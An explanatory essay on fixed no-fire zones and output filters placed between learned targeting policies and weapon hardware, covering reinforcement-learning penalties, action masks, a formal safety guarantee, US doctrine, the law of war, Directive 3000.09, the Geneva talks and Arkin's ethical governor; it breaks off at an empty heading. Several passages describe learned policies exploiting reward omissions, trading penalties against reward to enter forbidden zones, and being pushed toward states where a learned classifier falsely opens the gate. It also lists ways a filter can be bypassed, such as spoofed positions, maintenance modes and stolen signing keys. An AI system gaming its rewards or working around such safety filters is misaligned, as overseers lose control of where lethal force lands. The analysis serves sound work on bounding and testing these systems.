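# Fixed no-fire zones on weapons with learned targeting: what they can and cannot bound

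## Learned targeting, fixed zones and the filter between them

Armed forces mark places on the map where their own weapons may not strike, such as hospitals, places of worship, friendly positions or the far side of a border. An exclusion zone is any area where a rule fixed before the mission forbids weapon use or entry; the US military's version is the no-fire area. Commanders also set human approval points, which are steps in an attack where nothing further happens until a person agrees. Both kinds of rule are decades older than machine learning in weapons, and were developed for gunners whom a commander could question and programs that an engineer could read.

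Software trained from data doesn't fit that picture well. Nobody wrote down the rule it uses to pick a target, so nobody can check the rule line by line. This also makes a fixed zone look attractive, because if it works at all, it works whatever the training produced. We can say fairly exactly how far it works and under what conditions.

### What an autonomous weapon system is

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. Under the department's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A drone sent after "those six tanks" is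 therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if sent after "any T-72 in this valley".

Other bodies use similar definitions. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes a near-identical one from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and a June 2026 draft from the chair of the UN expert group on the subject that refers to systems able to "identify, select, and engage". There is still no agreement on what these words mean. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can carry out a whole attack alone, but their users' policy is to have a person make the final decision. The American definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, discussed in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*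 (2026), ordered an update of the directive. No new version appears to be public yet.

Even a fully autonomous weapon selects individual targets from a category that people have chosen. As Sari describes it, the operator usually writes a target profile in advance, and the weapon compares its sensor data with that profile until it finds a match. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found the same division of labour in loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears. People set the area, the loitering time and the category of target beforehand. They also set any exclusion zone beforehand.

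Decision-support tools are a separate class. They recommend targets or plans, and a human makes at least one decision between their output and any use of force. This distinction matters a good deal in law but less for zones, because a learned planning system can route an aircraft through forbidden airspace, as can a learned system that flies the aircraft itself.

### Which parts are learned

Engineers still write most of the code in a weapon with learned targeting by hand, including the autopilot loop that holds altitude, the fuze logic, the radio protocol and the software that stores the map. Other engineers can read this code.

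Training usually enters in two places. One is target recognition, which turns camera or radar data into a label and a confidence score. Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s, but Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that its performance dropped rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather, and that machine learning in weapons was still experimental because its behaviour was hard to predict. Militaries have since moved beyond experiments. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can find and attack targets with no operator involved.

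The other place is the targeting policy, which determines which target to attack, when, and by what route. A learned policy is produced by training, on data or in simulation, rather than written by hand. It maps what the system senses to what it does.

### How reward produces a policy

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard scheme. At each step the system is in a state $s$ (position, fuel, sensor readings) and takes an action $a$ (turn, descend, release). The world then moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ returns a number. For a strike drone that might be plus 10 for a destroyed target and minus 1 for every minute in the air. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training runs a great many simulated missions and nudges the policy's internal numbers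 in whatever direction raises the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The code of the finished policy is short and doesn't show how the policy will behave. It multiplies the inputs by a table of numbers, applies a simple function, and repeats. Whether the policy flies around a hospital or over it depends on the numbers in these tables, which can hold millions of entries, and no single entry means "hospital". Testers therefore have to run the policy and watch what it does. Ten thousand clean test flights over dry fields are decent evidence of how it will behave over dry fields, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave over the same fields under snow, or against an enemy who has started painting tanks to look like buses.

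Krasowski and colleagues list several ways a learned policy can go wrong. If the reward function omits an important detail, training can then produce behaviour that scores well by exploiting the omission. Even with a correct reward function, the trained policy is not guaranteed to be safe, and they cite earlier experiments in which learned policies performed poorly in states unlike those in training.

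### Penalty, mask and output filter

Suppose a drone has two routes to its launch point. The short one cuts through the corner of a hospital's exclusion zone and earns a reward of 10. The long one goes around the zone and earns 7 because it takes more time and fuel. If the reward includes nothing else, the drone learns to take the short route.

The obvious remedy, penalizing the forbidden act during training, keeps the drone out of the zone only when another route scores higher. With a penalty of 5, the short route nets 5 and the long route still earns 7, so the trained drone goes round. But on missions where an air-defence battery beside the long route cuts its value to 3, the short route scores higher. The drone then crosses the hospital's corner without any malfunction, because it was trained to choose the higher-scoring route.

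Chance makes the trade worse. Say the short route only skirts the zone, and gusts push the drone inside on a fraction $q$ of flights. Without the battery, the short route still scores higher whenever

$$10 - qc > 7, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad c < \frac{3}{q},$$

where $c$ is the penalty. If one flight in three strays, it takes a penalty above 9 to change the choice. If one in a hundred strays, it takes more than 300. No single finite penalty covers every small probability.

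A penalty of a million would be enough for nearly every purpose in a problem with two routes and known odds. A real policy, though, only approximates the best choice, and it has learned to account for the penalty only in situations that resemble its training. If the network fails to recognize the zone in some state, even a huge penalty has no effect there. Krasowski and colleagues therefore class penalties as soft constraints, because training usually produces a safer policy but gives no formal guarantee. The reward can also create a strong incentive to break limits. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained strike planners under limits that included closed airspace. The planner that ignored the limits earned the highest reward but broke a limit in 44% of its test missions.

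An action mask works on the choice itself. Before the policy picks, a hand-written test $\varphi(s,a)$ returns 1 for each action that it can verify as permitted and 0 for all others. The policy's probabilities then become

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

If the trained policy gave the short route a probability of 0.9 and the long one 0.1, the masked policy gives them 0 and 1. The formula doesn't include reward, so the drone takes the long route even though the air-defence battery now makes it a bad choice. Designers have to leave at least one permitted action in every state, such as standing down, or the formula divides by zero.

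An output filter leaves the policy unchanged and applies the same test $\varphi$ to each action the policy proposes, blocking forbidden actions before they reach the hardware. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways to substitute for a blocked action. Replacement uses a safe action, either drawn at random from the permitted set or supplied by a failsafe routine. Projection uses the permitted action closest to the proposal. Projection is natural for a heading: if 090 degrees crosses the zone and 072 just clears it, the vehicle flies 072. It is alarming for an aim point, because the nearest permitted aim point to a hospital may be the house across the street, which neither the policy nor any person chose. If the filter blocks a shot, the weapon should fire nothing in its place.

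Projection also moves every forbidden proposal to the edge of the permitted set, so a drone whose policy keeps steering it towards the hospital will spend its time along the boundary, where a small error in position does the most harm.

In their own experiments on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that masking, replacement and projection all kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for triggering the safety check improved training further. The two approaches combine well because the penalty trains the policy to need the filter less often. Unlike filters, penalties require no model of the vehicle or its surroundings, so engineers can penalise anything they can score afterwards. A filter needs a test that it can compute beforehand, such as "inside this polygon", and "looks like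 a civilian" is not that kind of test.

A policy trained behind a mask never receives a penalty for entering the zone, so nothing in its training would keep it out once someone removes the mask.

### The guarantee and its four conditions

A mask and an output filter work by the same logic, so from here on "filter" means either one. A filter is a fixed component that sits between the learned policy and the hardware and blocks or replaces forbidden actions.

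Let $Z^*$ be the places that really ought to be off limits and $Z$ the set stored in the filter. Let $E(x,a)$ be every place that action $a$ actually affects when the weapon takes it from position $x$, and let $\hat{E}(x,a)$ be the filter's prediction of those places. The navigation system reports a position $\hat{x}$ with a stated maximum error $\varepsilon$. The filter collects every place that the action might affect, given that error,

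$$F(\hat{x},a) = \bigcup_{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert \le \varepsilon} \hat{E}(x,a),$$

and passes the action only if $F(\hat{x},a)$ and $Z$ have no point in common. Then no policy, however its makers trained it, produces an effect in the forbidden places, provided that:

1. the map is correct and current, so that $Z$ contains all of $Z^*$;
2. the true position lies within $\varepsilon$ of the reported one;
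3. the prediction covers the real effects, so that $\hat{E}(x,a)$ contains all of $E(x,a)$;
4. every action passes through the filter, and the policy cannot alter the filter.

The proof takes four steps. Any action that reaches the hardware has passed the filter (condition 4), so $F$ does not overlap $Z$. The true position is among those the filter considered (condition 2), so $F$ contains the predicted effects from that position. The predicted effects contain the real ones (condition 3), so the real effects do not overlap $Z$ either. $Z$ contains everything that ought to be off limits (condition 1), so the real effects reach none of it. The policy $\pi$ appears in none of these steps, so the result holds whether the policy is well trained, badly trained or tampered with by an enemy, provided the enemy has tampered with nothing else.

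Meeting the map condition takes clerical and intelligence work. Somebody has to know that the building is a clinic, enter the right coordinates, and update them when the clinic moves. The filter enforces only the polygons stored in its memory, so it does not protect a newly opened clinic until someone adds it.

The filter's stated bound on position error has to be correct. A filter that allows for 30 metres of error when the real error is 400 can pass a strike on a protected building and log it as compliant. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals) and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, and an enemy uses all three deliberately. If a trained vision system supplies the position, its error on unfamiliar ground has no firm bound either, so the filter's input is subject to the same unpredictability that the filter was supposed to contain.

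Krasowski and colleagues require a model that over-approximates the real system, meaning that it covers everything the system can do and possibly more. The filter may then refuse a harmless action but never allows a harmful one. Where no such model exists, they say, safety cannot be proved. For a bomb, the model must cover fragments, wind and a guidance fault after release.

Movement is harder to constrain than a single shot, because a weapon can always stay on its rack but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. At 50 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, the turning radius is about 255 metres, so a drone flying straight at a boundary 200 metres away can no longer avoid crossing it. Krasowski and colleagues address this by verifying an action only if the next state is safe and offers at least one verified action. If the drone starts in a safe state, each later state is then safe too. A separate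 backup controller can provide the escape manoeuvre, as in some flight tests.

The last condition is that nothing can bypass the filter. A second path to the trigger, a maintenance mode, or a software update that replaces the stored map would each break the guarantee without changing the logic above. The U.S. Department of Defense has a general requirement for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference.

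### What happens outside the zone

The guarantee covers effects in $Z$ but not decisions made outside it. A drone could have a correct zone around a hospital, meet all four conditions, and still mistake a school bus two kilometres away for an armoured vehicle. The filter would allow the shot, since the bus is in a permitted location. Because the guarantee holds for every policy, one that fires at random everywhere outside $Z$ satisfies it as fully as a perfect one.

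A fixed no-fire zone therefore limits where a weapon acts but not how well it chooses targets, and much of what people fear from autonomous weapons concerns that choice. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, a definition that does not mention location. Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it when activating the weapon. Drawing a zone in advance does not discharge it either.

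The directive requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with its operators' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or obtain further input from an operator. The area limit works as an exclusion zone in which $Z$ is everything outside the permitted area, so the same proof applies. A smaller permitted area leaves fewer things for a bad choice to hit, but the learned policy still makes the choice inside it. The cases that follow test the four conditions one by one, and in several of them the harm or risk of harm is in an area where the rule allowed the weapon to act.

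## What US doctrine and the law of war require of place limits

### How a unit sets a no-fire area

The US military's rules for no-fire areas are in an appendix to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), a manual on using artillery, aircraft and warships in support of one another. The rules prohibit "joint fires or their effects" in a no-fire area. "Fires" includes shells, bombs and missiles, and a shell that lands outside the area still breaks the rule if its fragments enter it.

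A unit of any size may establish a no-fire area. Where possible, its staff should set the boundary along identifiable terrain. Otherwise they can use a series of map grids, or a centre point and a radius. On the map, they outline the area in solid black, fill it with diagonal lines, and label it with the letters NFA, the name of the headquarters and the time it takes effect. The manual's example belongs to a mechanized division and is labelled 080800ZAUG, meaning 8 August at 08:00 Universal Time. It has no end time, whereas the restrictive fire area in the same drawing expires after two days.

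Staff pass the new area to higher, lower and neighbouring units by message, database update or map overlay, and the operations cell should confirm that it has reached them all. This procedure gives a programmer nearly everything needed to build a filter, including a shape, a start time and an owner, but it doesn't ensure that the weapon's own copy is current. A drone that takes off at 07:30 and flies with its radio off will apply a zone that starts at 08:00 only if someone loaded the zone before take-off.

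Because the rule covers effects, the software has to account for how far the weapon can miss and how far its fragments travel. Suppose a no-fire area with a radius of 100 metres surrounds a clinic, and the weapon throws fragments up to 150 metres and misses by at most 20 metres. The software then has to reject every aim point within 270 metres of the centre, which closes 23 hectares to that weapon instead of 3. A weapon with a smaller warhead needs a smaller circle around the same clinic.

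Aircraft may fly over a no-fire area as long as their weapons have no effect there. Keeping aircraft out requires a no-fly area, which a separate airspace authority approves and publishes in its own order. A drone with learned routing and learned targeting therefore needs two maps, one of where it may fly and one of where its weapons may take effect.

The prohibition has two exceptions. The headquarters that set the area may approve fires inside it, one mission at a time. If an enemy inside the area attacks friendly forces, the commander under attack may fire back after deciding that they need immediate protection, but only with the minimum force needed to defend them.

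### Areas that restrict fire and areas that permit it

The no-fire area is the strictest of several measures that commanders lay over the same ground.

| Measure | Who may set it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No-fire area | A unit of any size | Prohibits fires and their effects, with two exceptions |
| Restrictive fire area | Normally a manoeuvre battalion or higher | Prohibits fires that exceed stated restrictions, unless the firing unit coordinates with the headquarters that set it |
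| Free-fire area | The commander with authority over the area, usually at division level or higher | Lets any weapon system fire without further coordination |
| Kill box | The component commander whom other forces are supporting | Lets forces attack surface targets within a block of ground and airspace without further coordination |

A company can forbid fire on a village, but declaring a free-fire area usually takes a division. This difference is sensible because a careless free-fire area can get the wrong people killed, while an unnecessary no-fire area usually results in a missed target.

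Commanders can also set the location, dimensions and restrictions of a restrictive fire area in advance and activate it when needed. This suits weapons that may lose contact, because only a short activation message has to get through. Designers could also have the weapon treat all such areas as active whenever it loses contact.

The kill box is the measure programmers are most likely to misunderstand. Inside one, aircraft may attack surface targets without terminal attack control, the procedure in which a trained controller directs each attacking aircraft and clears it to release weapons. The box also has restrictive features, which separate the attacking aircraft from friendly artillery and keep out aircraft and ground units that aren't taking part. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that neither a kill box nor a free-fire area authorizes indiscriminate fire. These measures remove only the need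 to coordinate with other friendly forces. An attacker must still establish that a lorry in a kill box is a military one.

A kill box makes a learned targeting policy riskier in one respect. It removes the controller, who was one of the people most likely to notice a bad choice of target, and provides no substitute.

### From lists to zones

The manual describes its restrictive measures as safeguards for friendly forces. Protected civilian sites go on the no-strike list, a database that the command's intelligence staff maintain. Nothing on the list may be targeted unless it loses its protected status. A separate restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions attached, such as a bridge that the commander wants to damage but not destroy. The 2019 edition separates the two lists, which the 2014 edition treated together.

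A list differs from a zone because staff can use it to check whether they may attack a particular building, but that check does not protect the building next door. If an ammunition store stands 80 metres from a listed clinic, the check allows an attack on the store because the store isn't on the list, even if the bomb that destroys it also wrecks the clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it imperative that the staff who plan fires review both lists and build suitable measures from them into every fire plan. They warn that failure to do so may lead to incidental deaths and injuries among civilians and damage to civilian objects near the target.

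Protecting a clinic depends on a hand-over from intelligence staff, who confirm that the building is a clinic, to fires staff, who decide what shape of no-fire zone to draw around it. If the fires staff forget to draw the zone, the weapon's filter will not include the clinic, even though it is on the no-strike list.

Software could do the conversion by drawing a circle around every entry and redrawing the circles whenever the list changes. This would prevent forgotten zones but not errors in the list, such as the outdated address that left the Chinese embassy in Belgrade unprotected in 1999. But with four listed sites per square kilometre, scattered at random, the 270-metre circles from the clinic example would put about 60% of a city off limits to that weapon. Commanders would probably respond by shrinking the circles or choosing zones by hand, which would again rely on staff judgment.

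### What happens to the exceptions in software

A filter that blocks every effect inside a no-fire area is stricter than the doctrine, which allows two ways in.

Mission-by-mission approval is fairly easy to code. The headquarters sends a signed message that names the mission, the place and an expiry time. The filter checks the signature and opens only that part of the zone until the approval expires. A person still makes the decision, and the filter's check uses no learned components. However, this adds a way to bypass the zone's restriction, which an enemy could exploit by stealing the signing key. An officer who approves requests out of habit would also weaken the restriction.

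Self-defence is much harder because a map can show only where a force is. Someone has to establish that a force inside the area is hostile and attacking, that the troops under attack are friendly, and that they need protection at once. Someone also has to work out the least force that would be enough to protect them.

Designers can leave this exception out. A platoon under fire from inside the zone then has to defend itself with other weapons. That matters very little for a drone that hunts air-defence radars far behind the front, but it may be unacceptable for one whose job is to support the platoon. Designers can also give the engaged commander a switch that lets the weapon fire into the zone. This option follows the doctrine most closely, because under the doctrine the commander determines that the force needs protection. The switch requires a working radio link at the moment when the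 enemy is most likely to be jamming it.

The remaining option is to let the weapon judge for itself. The filter's test, which used to pass an action only if its predicted effects $F$ missed the stored zones $Z$, then becomes

$$F(\hat{x},a)\cap Z=\emptyset \quad\text{or}\quad D(o)=1,$$

where $o$ is the sensor data and $D$ is a trained classifier that returns 1 when it detects an attack on friendly troops from inside the zone. The original guarantee held for every policy because nothing learned appeared in the proof. Now it holds only when $D$ makes no false alarms. Suppose $D$ gives a false alarm on one check in a thousand and the weapon checks once a second for half an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false opening is

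$$1-0.999^{1800}\approx 0.83.$$

Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, and an open gate leads to a shot only if the policy proposes one. But if engineers train the policy with this gate in the simulation, and the zone contains targets that earn a reward, the policy gets more reward in situations where $D$ returns 1. Training will push it towards those situations, including ones where $D$ is wrong.

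An absolute block with a switch for the commander seems the better design for most weapons, because it keeps the learned components out of the gate and errs towards not firing when the link fails.

### What the law protects

The law of war protects people and objects wherever they are, but commanders draw the no-fire zones around hospitals and schools. The law's main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. The United States still accepts the core duties of distinction and proportionality as customary law.

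Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

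Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If in doubt, attackers must presume that a house, school or place of worship is not serving the enemy's military action. Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection.

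No-fire areas are one practical way to carry out the duties in Article 57. The law itself provides for a few protected places, such as hospital zones, demilitarized zones and undefended towns, but these exist only once governments or commanders agree on or declare them.

No-fire zones do not always match legal protection. A farmer in an unmarked field has full civilian protection even with no zone nearby, so a strike outside every zone can be a war crime. A strike inside a zone can also be lawful, because a hospital from which fighters are shooting can lose its protection, normally after a warning and a reasonable time to comply, while the no-fire area around it is still in force. If a weapon's log records no zone violations, that shows the filter worked but is very little evidence that the attacks were legal.

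The law also limits what a permissive area can authorize. Article 51 forbids bombarding a town as a single military objective when it contains several clearly separate ones. Drawing a kill box around a town with four enemy command posts doesn't make the town a target, so an attacker still has to find and attack the command posts themselves.

Zones have an advantage over these articles because a computer can evaluate zones exactly. There is no agreed formula for "excessive", and the military advantage of an attack depends on the commander's plan as much as on anything a sensor can detect.

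### The geographic clause in Directive 3000.09

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 limited engagements to a timeframe that matched the intentions of commanders and operators. In 2023, the Department of Defense added a limit on geographic area, along with other environmental and operational constraints. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, welcomed the addition in an otherwise mostly hostile critique. A Pentagon official described the revision to the department's news service as "a clarification, not a major change".

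The clause sets no maximum size for the area. A commander who intends a drone to search a whole province complies as fully as one who limits it to a single crossroads, provided the drone stays within the plan. The clause also does not require a filter. Developers must test enough to give "sufficient confidence", and a learned policy that stayed inside its area throughout the tests could meet that standard without a fixed filter between the policy and the trigger.

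It can also be unclear whether a weapon is authorized to attack a target inside its permitted area. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The drones could hunt for single tanks without leaving their search area, but it's uncertain whether anyone has authorized them to, because a human chose to attack a formation that no longer exists.

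Much software that affects where weapons land is outside the directive. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapon systems, which probably excludes a learned planner that only proposes routes for crewed strike aircraft. It requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this approval. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. It isn't obvious how this applies to retraining, because a developer can retrain a targeting policy every week on new battlefield data without changing the code, and the policy's behaviour may still change a good deal.

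Human Rights Watch objects that officials can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and that nobody has defined the "appropriate levels of human judgment" on which the policy rests. It also says the wording has weakened since 2012, when the testing procedures were meant to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimize failures. The phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 version but not in the 2012 one.

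Their most telling point for exclusion zones is that the definition of "unintended engagement" has changed. In 2012 it meant a use of force *resulting in damage to* people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and in 2023 it became a use of force *against* such people or objects. In the earlier example of the ammunition store and the clinic, blast damage to the clinic would count as an unintended engagement under the old wording, but perhaps not under the new, because nobody aimed at the clinic. A defence official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the term, but the rule for no-fire areas is now clearer than the definition on this point because it explicitly covers effects.

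The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Pentagon to issue an update by 3 September and to review the directive every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Previously, the department only had to renew or cancel it within ten years. The September deadline seems to have passed without a published update. A November explainer from the news agency AFP, Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), still gives "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American standard, which is consistent with the old text remaining in force but does not prove it.

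A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary warning against a hasty rewrite. He listed "geographically delimited in use" among the properties the directive is meant to secure, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces. Congress was also working on its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a Senate committee had approved a defence bill that stressed human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

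The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that built in a list of forbidden places that only it could change would probably conflict with this clause. The clause leaves the armed forces free to choose the zones and to remove them.

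### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it asked for limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgment and control over each specific attack. It would also confine these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

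A little arithmetic shows why area and duration belong together. A commander who activates a weapon knows roughly what is in the area at that moment, and the knowledge goes stale as people move. Say that something the commander doesn't know about, such as a family in a car, appears $\lambda$ times per square kilometre per hour. If these arrivals are independent, the chance that the commander's picture is still correct after $t$ hours over an area of $A$ square kilometres is

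$$e^{-\lambda A t}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, a weapon that searches 2 square kilometres for half an hour has a 95% chance of meeting nothing new, while one that searches 50 square kilometres for six hours will meet something new 15 times on average. The real rate varies greatly between a desert and a suburb, which is presumably one reason the Red Cross proposes kinds of limit without giving figures.

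States have already agreed to similar language, though in a weak form, in United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 the convention's expert group, which includes the United States and Russia, adopted a report under which states "should", when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The report contains no figures either, and each state decides for itself when a limit is necessary.

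Treaty supporters hoped the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, would turn such language into law. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, more than 100 states wanted new rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year.

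Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. On 21 November, after an all-night session, they settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The target date is 2028, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

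Accounts differ on who was responsible for the collapse. According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian blamed Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also name the United States. Human Rights Watch notes that Washington had long resisted new international law on these weapons, and that its 2021 proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

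The consensus rule also applies to the new mandate, so any one of the 128 parties can keep a geographic limit out of the final text or insist that it stay voluntary. For now, the armed force that uses a weapon decides whether it has an exclusion zone and how large that zone is.

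## Arkin's ethical governor: an early design for a rule-based gate on weapons

A no-fire zone restricts where a weapon may fire. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed also restricting weapons by the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may shoot. He released his first report in October 2007, according to MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007). In its conclusions, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, he described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". A working prototype and a book followed in 2009, and the US Army Research Office funded the work. A survey, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), credits Arkin's team with the first program to reason explicitly about ethics.

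Arkin's case for the project was that soldiers have killed civilians in battle so regularly that robots could eventually do better, though never perfectly (Arkin, 2015, *Counterpoint*).

### How the governor decides

The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the robot's controller and its actuators, which makes it an output filter. It handles each proposed shot as follows:

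1. The controller proposes a lethal action, such as dropping a bomb on a convoy. The governor considers it only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. An evidence generator turns sensor readings, map data and mission data into plain statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks).
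3. The governor compares the perception system's confidence in the target's identity with a threshold that the mission's planners chose. Below the threshold, it blocks the shot.
4. It checks every active prohibition. A single one that applies blocks the shot.
5. It looks for an obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none applies, it blocks the shot.
6. A collateral damage routine searches for a weapon and a release position that would cause acceptable harm. If it finds none, the weapon stays silent.

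When the governor blocks a shot because of a prohibition, it also reports which one, so that the planning software or a person can choose another course.

If $T$ means that the target's identity is certain enough, $F$ is the set of prohibitions, $O$ the set of obligations, and $K$ means that the search succeeded, the weapon fires only when

$$T \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{o \in O} o \;\wedge\; K .$$

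The weapon never fires if its set of obligations is empty, whereas a plain zone filter allows every shot that stays clear of the zones. But the weapon can still fire when prohibitions are missing. If the programmers forget the rule on hospitals, or the map omits a hospital, the obligation to attack convoys still applies next to a hospital.

The 2009 prototype kept the laws of war in a long-term store that nobody could change without two-key permission, and mission rules in a short-term store. Every rule had an on/off flag, partly so that operators could override it, which gave them a way around the gate.

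### The search for an acceptable strike

The search uses a table that sets how much collateral damage is allowed for each level of a target's military necessity, from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows none, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration.

The routine starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and, from the rest, keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is within the table's limit, the routine returns that weapon and position. Otherwise it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again.

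The routine therefore minimizes harm for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that is good enough, so it can miss the least harmful strike overall. In the prototype's invented figures, a GBU-12, a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, and a Hellfire missile had 20%. A bomb that might kill one civilian could pass the test before the routine considered the missile. Trying the bomb first is defensible, because four Hellfires would together have only a 59% chance of success ($1-0.8^4$, if the shots are independent). But choosing the bomb means trading civilian risk against military success, and the search order determines that choice without anyone reviewing it.

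### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's robot simulator. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one demonstration, loosely modelled on a real event, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral inside a kill zone. The controller proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the soldiers were in a cemetery. The programmers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and prohibited attacks near such landmarks. The governor sent the reason to the planning software so that the software could inform the human commander.

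In another scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor rejected release positions that would damage either building and selected one for the GBU-12 that would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi. Every rule worked as written, yet the governor moved the strike to a place the controller had not proposed. This is the danger of substituting a nearby aim point for a forbidden one.

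The hospital rule was also weaker than a no-fire area. It covered only structural damage. In the sample figures for the bomb, structural damage extended up to 500 feet from the impact, but civilians were at risk out to 2,000 feet. A patient in the hospital garden, 1,000 feet from the impact, would count in the casualty estimate without triggering the prohibition. A no-fire area that included the garden would prohibit that release.

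### What the programmers and the simulator supplied

People wrote the rules, confidence thresholds, damage table and weapon figures by hand, and the simulator supplied the facts. When the governor checked the funeral, the software already treated it as settled that the people were enemy soldiers and the ground was a cemetery, so nobody had to infer either from a grainy infrared picture.

Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can identify targets accurately and attach a measure of uncertainty, though they admit that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Their demonstrations tested whether the governor's logic gave the right answer when its inputs were right, but not how it would perform with real sensors, a learned controller or an enemy trying to fool it.

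The wider design includes a companion program, the ethical adaptor, which can detect some errors after a strike by comparing the observed damage with the damage that the governor predicted. If the real damage is significantly worse, the program adds to a running total called "guilt". As the total rises, it shuts off classes of weapon, starting with the most destructive, and only an operator can restore them during the mission. This is a sensible check on the filter's model of weapon effects, but it works only after the model has failed and perhaps someone has been killed. Guilt also builds up more slowly on important missions, under weights that the designers chose arbitrarily.

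### Coordinates and recognised facts

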